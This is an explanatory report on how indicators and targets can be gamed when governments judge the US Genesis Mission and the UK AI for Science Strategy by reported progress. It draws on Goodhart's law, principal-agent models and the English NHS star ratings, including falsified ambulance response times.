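# Metric gaming when governments judge AI-for-science programmes by reported progress

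## What are governments promising from AI for science, and what do they report?

AI for science is the use of artificial intelligence to do or speed up scientific research, as distinct from research on AI itself. The best-known example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the three-dimensional structures of proteins. DeepMind trained it on the Protein Data Bank, an open archive to which researchers had submitted 172,816 experimentally determined structures by 2020, after almost fifty years of work. The database of AlphaFold's predictions now covers more than 200 million proteins. These figures come from the UK government's *AI for Science Strategy* (2025). They appeal to governments because, if AI could do the same for materials, medicines or reactors, work that takes decades might take years.

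Since late 2025, both the United States and the United Kingdom have built national programmes on that hope. The results may take a decade to show. Until then, ministers, legislators and the public have to judge the programmes largely by indicators that the programmes themselves report.

An indicator is a number or grade used to judge how well a programme is doing, such as the count of research projects under way. A target is a level of an indicator that a programme must reach, usually by a set date, such as the British target of trial-ready drugs within 100 days by 2030. Gaming means improving an indicator without improving, or while harming, what it stands for. It need not involve lying. A laboratory that splits one finding into three papers gets three publications instead of one without adding to knowledge, even if all three are accurate.

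Indicators can also measure inputs, outputs or outcomes. An input is something a programme uses, such as a grant. An output is something it produces, such as a prototype. An outcome is a change in the world that follows, such as a nuclear plant built in half the usual time. Taxpayers mostly care about outcomes, but these come late and have many causes. A programme can count its inputs on the day it spends them, so a young programme will nearly always have more to report about inputs.

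### The Genesis Mission

President Donald Trump launched the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025 with Executive Order 14363 (*Launching the Genesis Mission*, Federal Register, 2025), and likened the effort to the Manhattan Project. The order makes the Secretary of Energy responsible for carrying out the mission and gives "general leadership" to the President's science adviser. Darío Gil, the Department of Energy's under secretary for science, runs it. Its centrepiece is the American Science and Security Platform, which is to join the national laboratories' supercomputers with federal datasets, AI models and robotic laboratories. The order gave the Secretary 60 days to list at least 20 "science and technology challenges" and 270 days to try to show the Platform working on at least one of them.

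The Genesis Mission's best-known promise is to double the productivity and impact of US research and development (R&D) within a decade, an aim Gil (2025) stated in written testimony to the House science committee, *Testimony of the Honorable Dr. Darío Gil*. The executive order does not include that number. It says more loosely that Genesis will "dramatically accelerate scientific discovery" and "multiply the return on taxpayer investment". Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking*, describes goals that expanded over the year to include the doubling. This is a better account than *The Genesis Mission*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, which presents the doubling as the goal with which Trump launched the mission. The difference matters because the mission's formal reporting duties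 come from the order, so nobody has a formal duty to report on the doubling.

The department has also been inconsistent about what will double. In a press release quoted in Zhang (2025), *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*, it is "American science and engineering". In Gil's testimony it is R&D in the United States, and by June 2026 Gil was talking of a "trillion dollar-a-year R&D engine", according to Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade*. These are different quantities. According to Gil's testimony, the private sector accounts for nearly 70% of national R&D, so most of that R&D happens outside the department's laboratories and might speed up or slow down regardless of what Genesis does. The meaning of "double the productivity" is also far from settled.

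Some of the challenges are more concrete. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges*, which contains the original list of 26, promises nuclear power schedules at least twice as fast and operating costs more than 50% lower. The biotechnology target is faster industrial production "by orders of magnitude". For nuclear cleanup, the department quantifies the problem (a liability of about $540 billion over eight decades, and some 90 million gallons of highly radioactive tank waste) but promises only a "significant" reduction. For buildings, it promises lower costs and shorter construction times without giving figures. Even the nuclear power targets lack a baseline. American reactor projects have varied enormously in how long they took, so whoever later chooses the comparison will have considerable influence over whether the department has met its target.

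Genesis began without money of its own because Trump's order commits none. Zhang noted that the first awards, worth $320 million in December 2025, appear to combine new initiatives with programmes the Department of Energy had already planned. The department had opened some of these to applicants in 2024. By July 2026, federal agencies had committed over $5 billion and the portfolio stood at 278 projects, according to Stan's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (2026). In October, the department added 12 larger "Phase II" awards worth $159 million (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards*, 2026). The first-year total was then 297.

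The Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026), issued for the mission's first anniversary, leads with those 297 projects, spread over 369 institutions, and with 33 challenges, 20 participating agencies, a first new supercomputer and $2.5 billion in tools and computing from industry. Wilkinson put the number of agencies at around 15, and described the industry contribution as computing, access to models, and tokens, the units of text by which AI companies bill their customers. In July the department had announced partner commitments of just over $800 million, and its programme page, the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025), still lists that announcement. The figure roughly tripled in four months, but the dollar value of contributions in kind depends on how they are priced, and AI companies set their own prices.

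These headline numbers all measure inputs or count who has joined, which is understandable in a programme whose first large batch of projects dates from July. The anniversary figures therefore show how well the department has mobilised people and machines, but do not yet measure scientific results.

Congress has been less enthusiastic. For fiscal year 2027 the White House asked for $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, to be taken from the department's existing Office of Science. That office's budget would have fallen from $8.25 billion to about $7.14 billion, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*. The House bill did not fund the new office. The Senate's draft allows up to roughly $467.8 million for Genesis-related work across three offices. Until the chambers agree, the department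 is operating on stopgap funding at 2026 levels, which Wilkinson reported will expire on 11 December. Gil disputes reports that the under secretary's office is diverting other research funds to Genesis, according to Zhang's (2026) *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

### What the mission has to report

Section 6 of the order requires the Secretary of Energy to report to the President on six matters within a year, and every year after that. Gil gave a second list in December 2025, when Representative Jeff Hurd asked how to assess the mission. He named four measures of success, which Zhang recorded. The written testimony contains none. The table sorts both lists.

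| Measure | Where it comes from | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Operating status and capabilities of the Platform | Order, item 1 | Input |
| Integration of laboratories and partners, with shared computing, data and facilities | Order, item 2 | Input |
| User engagement, including student researchers and training | Order, item 3 | Output |
| Research efforts and results: "measurable scientific advances", publications, prototypes | Order, item 4 | Output |
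| Partnerships with companies: joint projects, technology transitions, commercialisation | Order, item 5 | Mostly output; outcome where a technology comes into real use |
| Needs for new legal authorities or support from other agencies | Order, item 6 | None (a request) |
| AI computing capacity, in calculations per second | Gil | Input |
| Size of datasets and their readiness for AI | Gil | Input |
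| Problem-solving ability of the AI models | Gil | Output |
| Adoption of the models by scientists | Gil | Output |

Some of these labels are open to argument. A finished AI model is an output for the team that built it and an input for the chemist who uses it, and from the chemist's side all four of Gil's measures describe equipment. But none of them is an outcome on any reading, because a laboratory could have more computing, cleaner data, better models and many enthusiastic users and still discover nothing it would not have discovered anyway. According to Nextgov, Gil went further in June 2026 and listed the creation of AI models tailored to science, which evaluators would usually call an output, among the most important "measurable outcomes" for grading the mission.

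The order is somewhat better. Its fifth item comes closest to what the public would notice, because a technology that moves into commercial use has at least passed a test set by someone outside the programme. Its fourth item uses the word "outcomes" but gives publications and prototypes as examples. The phrase "measurable scientific advances" could mean a lot or very little, depending on who picks the advances and how they are measured, and the order specifies neither. The sixth item deserves more attention than it gets, because it has the department report the mission's progress to the President and ask for more powers and support in the same document. An honest manager can do both, but the wish for more support could affect how the department describes its progress.

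None of the six items requires reporting progress against the challenges' own numbers, such as the nuclear schedules and costs. Separately, the order requires the Secretary to review and update the list of challenges each year "to reflect progress achieved" and new priorities. This is sensible in a field that moves so fast, but it also lets the department revise the list against which others will judge it. The department could drop a challenge that was going badly, though so far the list has grown.

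The department heard these worries in February 2026, when it brought more than 400 people from universities and research philanthropies to a summit near Washington. The Department of Energy's *Summaries of Participant Breakout Sessions* (2026) reports strong consensus in the sessions on research productivity that counts of publications and citations lag behind events and are poor proxies, or stand-ins for a goal that nobody can measure directly. Participants warned against "simplistic metrics that are easily gamed". They preferred to look at new capabilities, validated models, the movement of technology into practical use, and the rate of progress on the challenges. Some wanted deliberately "fuzzy" metrics so that researchers would attend to results instead of the score. Department staff compiled the summaries with AI tools and removed all names, so readers cannot tell how many people held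 each view. The order still lists publications among the results to report.

The first annual report was due on 24 November 2026, the day the department published its anniversary fact sheet. No public copy of the report had appeared by early December, but the Secretary may still have met the deadline, because the order requires the report to go to the President and does not require anyone to publish it. The President may therefore have a complete and candid report. People outside the government must rely on the fact sheet, which has no required contents.

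### The British strategy

The UK published its plan on 20 November 2025, four days before Trump's order, and presented it as following the lead of the US and the EU. The plan is much smaller than the American one. The government set aside up to £137 million, part of a £2 billion AI investment between 2026 and 2030, for five fields: engineering biology, fusion energy, materials science, medical research and quantum technologies. The plan is built around a handful of "missions", compared with 33 challenges in the US. The strategy defines missions as specific, timebound and ambitious targets that only AI-enabled breakthroughs can reach. The government launched one mission with the strategy and planned to choose others during 2026.

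Mission One is to "develop trial-ready drugs within 100 days by 2030" and to help deploy new treatments faster. The work concentrates on the preclinical phase, the laboratory research done before a drug is tested in people. It includes £8 million for OpenBind, a consortium generating data on how drug molecules attach to proteins, and large allocations of time on public supercomputers. The target is admirably definite compared with a doubling of national productivity, because it has a number and a date and concerns something that might one day benefit patients.

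The British strategy does not define when the 100 days begin, how many drugs must meet the limit, or when a drug counts as ready. According to a footnote, an mRNA vaccine became available in 63 days during the Covid-19 pandemic because scientists had already worked on the technology for other diseases. The 63 days are counted from the arrival of the virus, and including that earlier work would make the total many years. A team could therefore meet the target, without breaking any rule, by doing much of the difficult research before starting the clock.

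A smaller target in the strategy has a similar weakness. Over five years, the government aims to "initiate" the doctoral training of at least 1,000 researchers who can combine AI with a scientific field. Starts are easier to count than completions, but a student who leaves after a year still adds one to the total. The strategy also promises a progress review every 12 months to see whether the large allocations of supercomputer time serve the missions, but it does not name who will carry it out.

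### Who gains from good numbers

In the United States, universities, companies and laboratories carry out the projects and report their progress to the department. The Secretary reports to the President through the science adviser and the Office of Management and Budget, which draws up the President's budget. The science adviser also leads the mission, and is therefore partly responsible for the programme the report describes. Of those who handle the report, only the budget office has a standing incentive to question favourable results, although it too works for the President who launched the mission.

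Good numbers benefit those involved at each step. Research teams want their next award, and in October Gil praised the Phase II teams for having "already demonstrated what is possible", which signals to the rest of the portfolio what kind of results the department values. Companies that have contributed computing and models to the mission can showcase their products if the science goes well. The department needs support from Congress. Gil told Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026) that Genesis will last only if lawmakers appropriate more for research and pass a bipartisan law to make the mission permanent. He linked performance to funding more directly when he told Wilkinson that the department's good execution was part of the case for additional investment. The White House has a presidential initiative to celebrate, and the anniversary fact sheet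 has Trump's name in its title.

Members of Congress are the exception because they are divided. At the December 2025 hearing, the committee's Republican chair, Brian Babin, credited the previous summer's budget law with helping to start Genesis. Deborah Ross, a Democrat, spoke of cuts to the department's research and the dismissal of scientists, according to Zhang. A legislator in Ross's position has good reason to scrutinize flattering figures. But under the order, Congress does not receive the annual report. It gets hearings, demonstrations and technical assistance, most of which the department prepares.

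These pressures favour inflated results, but they are not evidence that anyone in either country has inflated one. Nor are they a reason for the programmes to report less. The money is public and has rival uses, as the proposed cut to the Office of Science shows. CSIS expects the mission to take funds and computing time from other research, and the scientists who lose them are entitled to ask what the country got in return. Genesis is also supposed to run for a decade, and Trump's term ends in January 2029, so someone who did not launch it will have to decide whether to continue it, and will need a record on which to base that decision. Keeping the figures private would not remove the incentive to inflate them. Project teams would still compete for awards and the department would still compete for money, but fewer outsiders would be able to notice a wrong number.

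## Why does a measure go wrong once people are judged by it?

### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

A measure often works well until somebody's money or job depends on it. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s central banks began setting targets for the money supply, because it seemed to move in step with spending and hence with inflation. Each bank tended to choose the definition of money that had shown the most stable link to spending. By 1975 many of these links had broken down, and the breakdowns looked worst for the definitions the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once the authorities put pressure on it "for control purposes".

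Goodhart tells this story in an encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018), where he calls the law a "throwaway line" based on limited observation. He says the oil shock and inflation of 1973–74 would probably have disturbed some of the links anyway. The line lasted because people in many other settings also change what they do when someone starts to control them through a figure. Goodhart adds that authorities that have set a target often want to show that they have met it, and may tolerate manipulation so that they can claim success. Overseers, as well as the people they judge, can therefore put pressure on a number. In the Genesis Mission, the Department of Energy both chooses the challenges and reports on the results.

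The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, not Goodhart, wrote the best-known wording of Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, an entry in a glossary of open research, traces the wording to her 1997 article on the auditing of British universities. Her version is stronger than Goodhart's, which claimed only a tendency.

According to *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020), Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on how to evaluate social programmes, had independently reached a similar conclusion slightly earlier. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his formulation that the more a quantitative indicator is used in social decisions, the more it is exposed to "corruption pressures" and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt" the activity it should be tracking.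 These are separate effects. If a laboratory counts the same material twice, the indicator becomes less accurate but the research is unchanged. If the laboratory stops checking its materials in order to propose more of them, the research itself gets worse, and replacing the indicator will not restore the lost checks.

### Taking a part for the whole

Neither law explains why this happens. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, took a step towards an explanation by asking what a government must assume when it runs a service by targets. The government sets measurable targets in advance, monitors performance, and attaches consequences to the results. This makes sense only if the measured part of the work can stand for all of it. Bevan and Hood call this assumption synecdoche, after the figure of speech in which a part stands for the whole.

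The assumption would be risky even if everyone were honest, because good indicators are scarce and much of what matters has no usable data at all. Bevan and Hood borrow a distinction between "dials" and "tin openers". A dial gives a reading that an overseer can rely on. A tin opener gives only a reason to investigate, and it will sometimes raise false alarms or miss real trouble. In *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, they class hospital waiting times as a dial and mortality as a tin opener, since a hospital may have many deaths because it treats very sick people.

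Few measures of research show performance directly. The speed of a new supercomputer does, because engineers can run a standard test on it. Counts of publications, prototypes and scientists using an AI model can only prompt further questions, because a sudden rise in any of them might mean better science, or only that people have started counting differently. Nobody can tell in time for an annual report whether a finding will still stand in ten years.

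*When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge* (2026) describes the same substitution in research funding. Funders look at publication records, preliminary data, detailed work plans and the make-up of the research team because these once seemed to predict new knowledge. Once funding depends on them, applicants work on them for their own sake. The Genesis team rule is clearly open to this kind of gaming. *美“创世纪计划”首批AI研究资助名单公布* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting in *Science*, reports that applicants had six weeks to form a team with members from at least two of three groups: universities and research institutes, the department's national laboratories, and private companies. Mixed teams may well do better work, but a team that adds a company's name in the fifth week meets the rule as fully as one whose members have worked together for years. Both add a partner to the total in the department's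 fact sheet.

### Ratchets, thresholds and neglected work

Bevan and Hood describe three kinds of gaming that were common in Soviet industry and that any target system is likely to invite.

The ratchet effect arises when next year's target depends on this year's result. A manager who beats the plan by a wide margin is given a harder one, and so, in a saying that Bevan and Hood quote from the economic historian Alec Nove, a wise director "fulfils the plan 105 per cent" but never 125. Suppose a laboratory team has confirmed 40 new catalysts by December against a target of 30. It might report 32 and hold back eight, so that it starts January with a quarter of next year's target already met. Other scientists would then receive eight useful catalysts months late. Genesis has the conditions for this at the level of the whole mission, because its challenges are updated every year. Individual teams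 face an opposite pressure, because they are competing for larger awards and a team that holds back results might lose.

In the threshold effect, performance crowds around a target because those below it try harder and those well above it can slip without penalty. Science has a familiar threshold in the p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as striking as the observed one if there were no real effect. Many fields treat a result with a p-value below 0.05 as publishable. This encourages p-hacking, which means trying different analyses of the same data until one gives a value below 0.05. A researcher who reaches 0.049 has little reason to run another test that might raise the value. *Below the Surface* (2026) presents p-hacking as a case of Goodhart's law, and cites a large psychology project that repeated published studies and reproduced only 36 of 97 significant results. P-hacking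 is unlikely to account for all the failures, because small samples and chance also produce findings that do not repeat.

Output distortion means reaching the target by neglecting work that nobody measures. In research, the neglected work is typically replication. Repeating someone else's experiment takes as long as doing a new one and earns much less credit, although science relies on such checks to correct its mistakes. *Below the Surface* attributes the near-disappearance of replication studies to the incentive system and notes calls for funds reserved for them. AI may add a different distortion. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) cites a finding by Hao and colleagues that AI raises the productivity of individual scientists while their combined work clusters around established topics. A programme that counted papers per scientist would record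 the higher productivity but not the narrower range of topics.

A change in the rules can ease one of these problems and worsen another. If an overseer bases each laboratory's target on its own past results, strong laboratories can no longer meet it with little effort, but they now have a reason to hide what they can do. If every laboratory gets the same target, hiding their ability gains them nothing, but their results cluster around that target again.

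### Who games, and what the overseer can see

How much gaming occurs depends on motive as well as opportunity. Bevan and Hood sort providers into four types, which would respond differently to an awkward result, such as a team's best material working in one test out of five.

- "Saints" would write to the funder and point out the four failures, even if they did not share all of the funder's goals.
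- "Honest triers" would leave all five tests in the published data without drawing attention to them.
- "Reactive gamers" believe in the programme's goals too, but would report the one success if they had a reason to and thought they could get away with it.
- "Rational maniacs" reject the goals and would falsify data to hide what they were doing. Bevan and Hood's example is Harold Shipman, an English doctor who murdered at least 215 patients.

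Government by targets can work if saints and honest triers are in the majority and stay that way. Keeping that majority is harder than having it at the start, because an honest trier who watches a reactive gamer win the next grant learns that honesty can lose funding. Bevan and Hood suspect that gaming drives out honest behaviour. They add that the mix of people matters less if reliable measures cover enough of what is important.

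The overseer usually does not know the mix of types, and the reported figures will not reveal it. If a programme announces that it has met its target of 50 new battery materials, any of the following may be true:

1. All is well. The materials are good and no other work has suffered.
2. The materials are good, but the laboratories produced them by neglecting unmeasured duties such as training students or maintaining equipment.
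3. All 50 materials meet the written definition of "new", and no battery maker could use any of them.
4. The laboratories missed the target and concealed this by stretching a definition or inventing data.

The figure is 50 every time. An overseer who wants to know which situation has arisen needs information from outside the reporting system.

### A laboratory with 100 hours

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) shows that a reward can do harm even when the measure is perfectly accurate and nobody lies. In its model, a "principal" pays an "agent" to do several tasks. The principal benefits from all the tasks but can measure only some of them. The wage is αx + β, where x is measured performance, α is the strength of the incentive, and β is a fixed salary. The agent will do a certain amount of work for the salary alone and, if no task brings extra pay, does not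 mind how that work is divided between tasks.

Suppose now that one task is unmeasured but essential, so the whole job is worthless without it. If α is above zero, the agent puts all effort into the measured task, because only that task raises the agent's pay, and the principal gets nothing of value. If α is zero, the agent divides effort between the tasks as the principal asks, so the best contract is a fixed salary. The paper uses this result to explain why homeowners seldom pay builders a bonus for finishing on time, even though delays are common and miserable. A bonus for speed would lead builders to work less carefully, and care is harder to measure than speed.

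The same reasoning applies to a laboratory that searches for new materials. It has 100 hours to divide between proposing candidates (e1) and checking them (e2). The true value of its work is e1 × e2, since unchecked proposals are useless and there is nothing to check without proposals. An even split gives the highest value, 50 × 50 = 2,500, because moving d hours from one task to the other gives (50 + d) × (50 − d) = 2,500 − d². If the funder rewards only proposals, the laboratory spends all 100 hours proposing. Its output on the funder's indicator doubles compared with the even split, but the true value of its work falls to 100 × 0 = 0.

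This is harsher than real life, because the agent in the model does not care which task gets done, so even the smallest reward for proposing ends all checking. Most scientists do care, so suppose instead that the laboratory's satisfaction is the true value of its work plus *a* points for every hour spent proposing. It will then spend 50 + *a*/2 hours on proposals, up to the limit of 100.

| Reward per hour of proposing (*a*) | Hours proposing | Hours checking | True value |
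|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 20 | 60 | 40 | 2,400 |
| 80 | 90 | 10 | 900 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

A weak incentive reduces the value to the funder by 100 points and a strong one eliminates it, because the loss grows with the square of the distortion. If the laboratory works a fixed 100 hours, offering no reward is best. But rewards can also draw out extra effort. If a reward of 10 led the laboratory to work 110 hours, it would spend 60 hours proposing and 50 checking, which is worth 3,000 points. A weak incentive would then be better than either a strong one or none.

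Holmström and Milgrom's supporting evidence comes from companies. In the American fast-food business, franchise owners keep at least 90% of their sales after royalties, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus. This pattern fits the model, since an owner also gains from looking after the restaurant's long-term value and a salaried manager does not. The evidence does not test the theory in research, but *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) applies the model to science, where effort can shift from difficult verification to whatever gets a paper accepted. AI probably makes the imbalance worse, because a computer can propose a thousand materials overnight but someone still has to make and test them.

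### Why the best-looking projects disappoint

A measure can also mislead when nobody changes their behaviour because of it. If an overseer picks the projects with the highest scores, those scores will, on average, overstate how good the projects are.

Suppose that each project's score is its true quality plus random noise, such as a lucky experiment or a generous reviewer. The noise is as likely to help as to hurt. A project gets an exceptional score partly by being good and partly by being lucky, and the picked group will contain more than its share of luck. If quality and noise both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the expected true quality of a project is

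average quality + (score − average score) × V_q / (V_q + V_n),

where V_q is the variance, or spread, of true quality and V_n is the variance of the noise. When the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half. The best-looking projects are then on average only half as far above the mean as they appear.

The Department of Energy counts 297 projects in the mission's first year. Suppose it scored them all, that true quality averaged 50 points with a standard deviation of 10, and that the noise in the scores also had a standard deviation of 10. If the department then wrote up the ten highest scorers as success stories, their scores would average about 81 and their true quality about 66. The ten would be well above average, and choosing them would be reasonable. But a reader who took the stories at face value would think them twice as far above average as they were, and one who took them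 as typical of the other 287 would make a larger error. This would happen even if nobody exaggerated anything. If the noise were larger, as it may be for projects less than a year old, the scores would overstate the winners' quality even more.

Genesis selects projects more than once. According to 王, it chose its first 278 from over 5,000 proposals, a success rate below 5.6%. Nearly all of them received between $500,000 and $750,000 for nine months of work. Teams whose first phase goes well can then apply for $6 million to $15 million. Stephen Streiffer, who directs Oak Ridge National Laboratory, guesses that about one in ten will succeed. New results from the nine months should correct for some of the luck in the first round. Reusing the preliminary data that helped win the first award would not, because the same lucky result would count twice.

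Repeated selection can also change how a whole field works. In a model by Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath, which *Below the Surface* and *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* both discuss, laboratories succeed by publishing. Weak methods yield publishable results faster than careful ones, so laboratories that use weak methods thrive and other scientists adopt those methods. Research gets steadily worse although no one in the model sets out to cheat. Codes of conduct would do little about this because they address intentions.

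The halving is a comparatively mild case, because with bell-shaped noise a higher score still means better expected quality. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on how often the gap between measure and goal is extremely large. If huge gaps are common enough, the very top scores mostly reflect the gap, and pushing the measure further becomes useless to the goal ("weak" Goodhart) or even harmful to it ("strong" Goodhart). Large gaps are plausible in claims that AI has made some task many times faster, because a badly chosen baseline can inflate a speed-up tenfold or a hundredfold.

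### Telling the failures apart

Manheim and Garrabrant sort these failures by cause into "regressional", "extremal", "causal" and "adversarial" variants of Goodhart's law. Darío Gil proposed scientists' adoption of the mission's AI models as one measure of Genesis's success, and that measure could go wrong in all four ways.

In regressional failure, selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for noise. If the department picked the laboratories that used the models most in one month, some would be there only because a deadline fell in that month. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this failure unavoidable with any inexact measure, but *Embedded Agency* (2019) rates it the easiest to correct. An overseer who knows roughly how noisy the measure is can discount the top scores, as in the formula above.

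Extremal failure is harder to foresee because the measure did track the goal over the range people had observed. Laboratories that use the models daily may well achieve more than those that use them monthly, but a laboratory that sends a million automated queries a day may just have a badly written program. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a wind gauge, which can read too low once the wind exceeds what it was designed for. Discounting for ordinary noise does not help here, so the overseer needs evidence from the extreme range itself.

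Selection alone causes both of those failures, but causal failure begins when the overseer intervenes. Suppose that productive laboratories tend to adopt new tools early because they have capable staff and money to spare. A department that sees adoption and productivity rise and fall together may order every laboratory to adopt the tools. Adoption will then rise everywhere, but productivity may not, because it depended on the staff and the money. The laboratories have complied in good faith, and the overseer has mistaken a correlation for a cause. Comparing laboratories that received the tools with similar ones that did not would reveal the mistake.

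Adversarial failure requires someone whose goals differ from the overseer's. A laboratory director who wants the next grant could raise reported use by telling staff to log in to the model every morning and then carry on as before. The ratchet effect, taking hours from checking and inventing data are all adversarial failures, although some deserve much more blame than others. The usual illustration is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed the snakes, though Manheim and Garrabrant doubt the history. Statistical corrections are unreliable against people who learn them and adapt.

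The variants often occur together, but they are worth separating. An overseer who doesn't distinguish them may punish honest laboratories for bad luck or dismiss cheating as noise.

### When a target should work

Targets can still be useful. Holmström and Milgrom's result depends on the measured and unmeasured tasks competing for the same hours. When doing one makes the other easier, the case for rewarding the measured task gets stronger. For example, if a robotic laboratory records the properties of each material while making it, rewarding the number of materials made would also produce checks on them.

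Where the tasks do compete, the funder can assign them to different people. Holmström and Milgrom find that the easily measured tasks should go to one worker with strong incentives, and the others to a different worker with weaker incentives. In the example, one group would be rewarded for proposing materials, and another would check them on a fixed salary. The funder could also reward materials that an outside laboratory has made and confirmed. In the simple model this amounts to paying for e1 × e2, and a laboratory would then choose the even split.

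Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) show in *Goodhart's law and machine learning* that a forecaster can in principle also allow for distorted data in advance, if they know how much effort it takes people to distort it. This condition is hard to meet in research, where the effort needed to make a result look better varies from one experiment to the next.

Targets are safest where a measure covers nearly everything that matters. A deadline for delivering a supercomputer of a stated speed is a sound target. A deadline for "trial-ready" drugs, such as Britain's, is less sound, because much of the value lies in whether the drugs later work in patients. Where reliable measures cover only part of the goal, as in most research, much depends on whether people report honestly and continue to do so once the figures bring rewards and penalties. Bevan and Hood studied this question in the English health service,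 where managers risked dismissal over poor results.

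## What happened when public services were run by targets?

The English health service is the best-studied case because the government attached harsh consequences to its targets and the rest of the United Kingdom did not follow. From 2001 to 2005 the government published a yearly "star rating", from zero to three stars, for each trust, the body that runs a group of hospitals or an ambulance service in the National Health Service (NHS). The ratings covered hospitals first, ambulance services from 2002, and the other kinds of trust from 2003. A few "key targets", such as maximum waiting times, counted more than a longer list of other indicators.

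Trusts with three stars won public praise and more freedom from central control, while those with none faced public humiliation and their chief executives could lose their jobs. The health secretary called the first 12 hospitals to receive no stars the "dirty dozen", and six of their chief executives soon left their posts, according to *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009). Nurses at one hospital without stars demanded changing rooms because strangers were accosting them in the street when in uniform.

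### Shorter waits for operations

In the early 1990s, some NHS patients waited more than two years for a planned operation. English targets set a maximum wait of 18 months by March 2001 and lowered it in steps to six months by 2005. At the end of March 2003, England reported almost nobody waiting more than 12 months. Bevan and Hood put the equivalent shares at 10% of waiting patients in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

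The four UK countries make a good comparison because all have tax-funded health services that are largely free to patients, and they followed broadly the same policies until 1999. Devolution then gave Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland control of their own services. They also set goals for waiting times but, unlike England, did not rank hospitals publicly or dismiss managers who fell short. This is a natural experiment, in which political events rather than researchers expose similar places to different policies.

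*Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2007) compared England with Scotland using difference-in-differences. The estimated effect was the change in England after the policy began minus the change in Scotland over the same years. If the share of patients waiting over six months had fallen by 5 percentage points in England and risen by 2 in Scotland, for example, the estimated effect would be a fall of 7 points. The method assumes that the two countries would have followed parallel trends without the policy, and the paper found no significant difference between their trends before devolution.

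The share waiting over six months fell by 6 to 9 percentage points relative to Scotland, depending on the data used. The lower estimate was a cut of about a fifth from the 1997 level, and the cut for waits over 12 months was about 60%. Both governments were also spending more on health. When Propper and colleagues allowed for spending or staff numbers, the estimated effects generally shrank but remained significant.

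Scotland's mild regime also produced flattering figures, which could easily have led to the opposite conclusion. The published figures left out patients whom hospitals had coded as unavailable for treatment, along with others such as those of low clinical priority. In December 2002 almost 109,000 people were waiting in Scotland, but the official statistics counted fewer than 79,000. On those statistics Scotland had fewer long waits than England and met its own 12-month target. Once Propper and colleagues added back the omitted patients whose waiting times were known, Scotland had more waits over six months than England from 2000 and missed the target. They mention that hospitals may have used the codes to move long waiters off the list, but could not establish whether they did.

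The comparison cannot separate the effect of the targets from that of publication or the threat of dismissal, because England introduced all three together. Bevan and Hamblin suspect that much of the effect came from damage to reputation. They cite an experiment in Wisconsin by the health researcher Judith Hibbard, in which one set of hospitals had its quality results published, another received its results privately and a third received none. The hospitals with published results made significantly greater efforts to improve, although they did not lose patients when their results were poor. Scotland matched England's performance after it strengthened accountability against targets, according to LSE's *Improving public services through ambitious targets and tough sanctions for failure*. This makes it less likely that the English gains came from something specific to England.

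### Eight minutes

In 2001, ambulance services in England and Wales were supposed to reach 75% of "category A" calls, those that might be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. In 2000–01, before the star ratings covered ambulances, only three of 32 English trusts met this target. By 2004–05, 26 of 31 did.

Wales had the same target without the ratings and never met it, even after the government lowered it to 65% and then to 60%. An official audit found that Wales spent more per head on ambulances than rural English services and performed worse. Scotland and Northern Ireland, which adopted the target later, were also reaching fewer than 60% of such calls in time.

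The Commission for Health Improvement, then the inspectorate, examined the English ambulance records. In accurate records, the number of responses declines unevenly as the minutes pass, with no abrupt change at eight minutes. Some trusts had a spike just under eight minutes and a sudden shortage just over it. The Commission used the number of response times between 7:01 and 8:00 minutes to predict how many should fall between 8:01 and 9:00. In most of the trusts with a marked break at eight minutes, the actual number was outside the range that chance would explain. Staff in about a third of trusts had "corrected" late responses so that they appeared to be on time.

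The inspectors had to interpret the evidence carefully, because odd patterns in the recorded times can have innocent causes. One service had a spike at every whole minute because its staff entered many times by hand and rounded them. The commission estimated that the most dramatic corrections improved a trust's reported performance by at most 6%, while performance against the target had risen by up to 20% since 1999. The fraudulent re-timing of calls therefore explains only part of the improvement.

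Bevan and Hamblin were more troubled by the definitions. Each trust decided for itself what counted as a category A call, and the share of emergency calls in that category ranged from under 10% to over 50%. Trusts also started the clock at different moments. For example, a trust that classes 300 calls as category A and reaches 200 of them within eight minutes scores 67% and misses the 75% target. If it then moves 34 of the late calls to a less urgent category, it scores 200 out of 266, or 75.2%, and passes without any ambulance arriving sooner.

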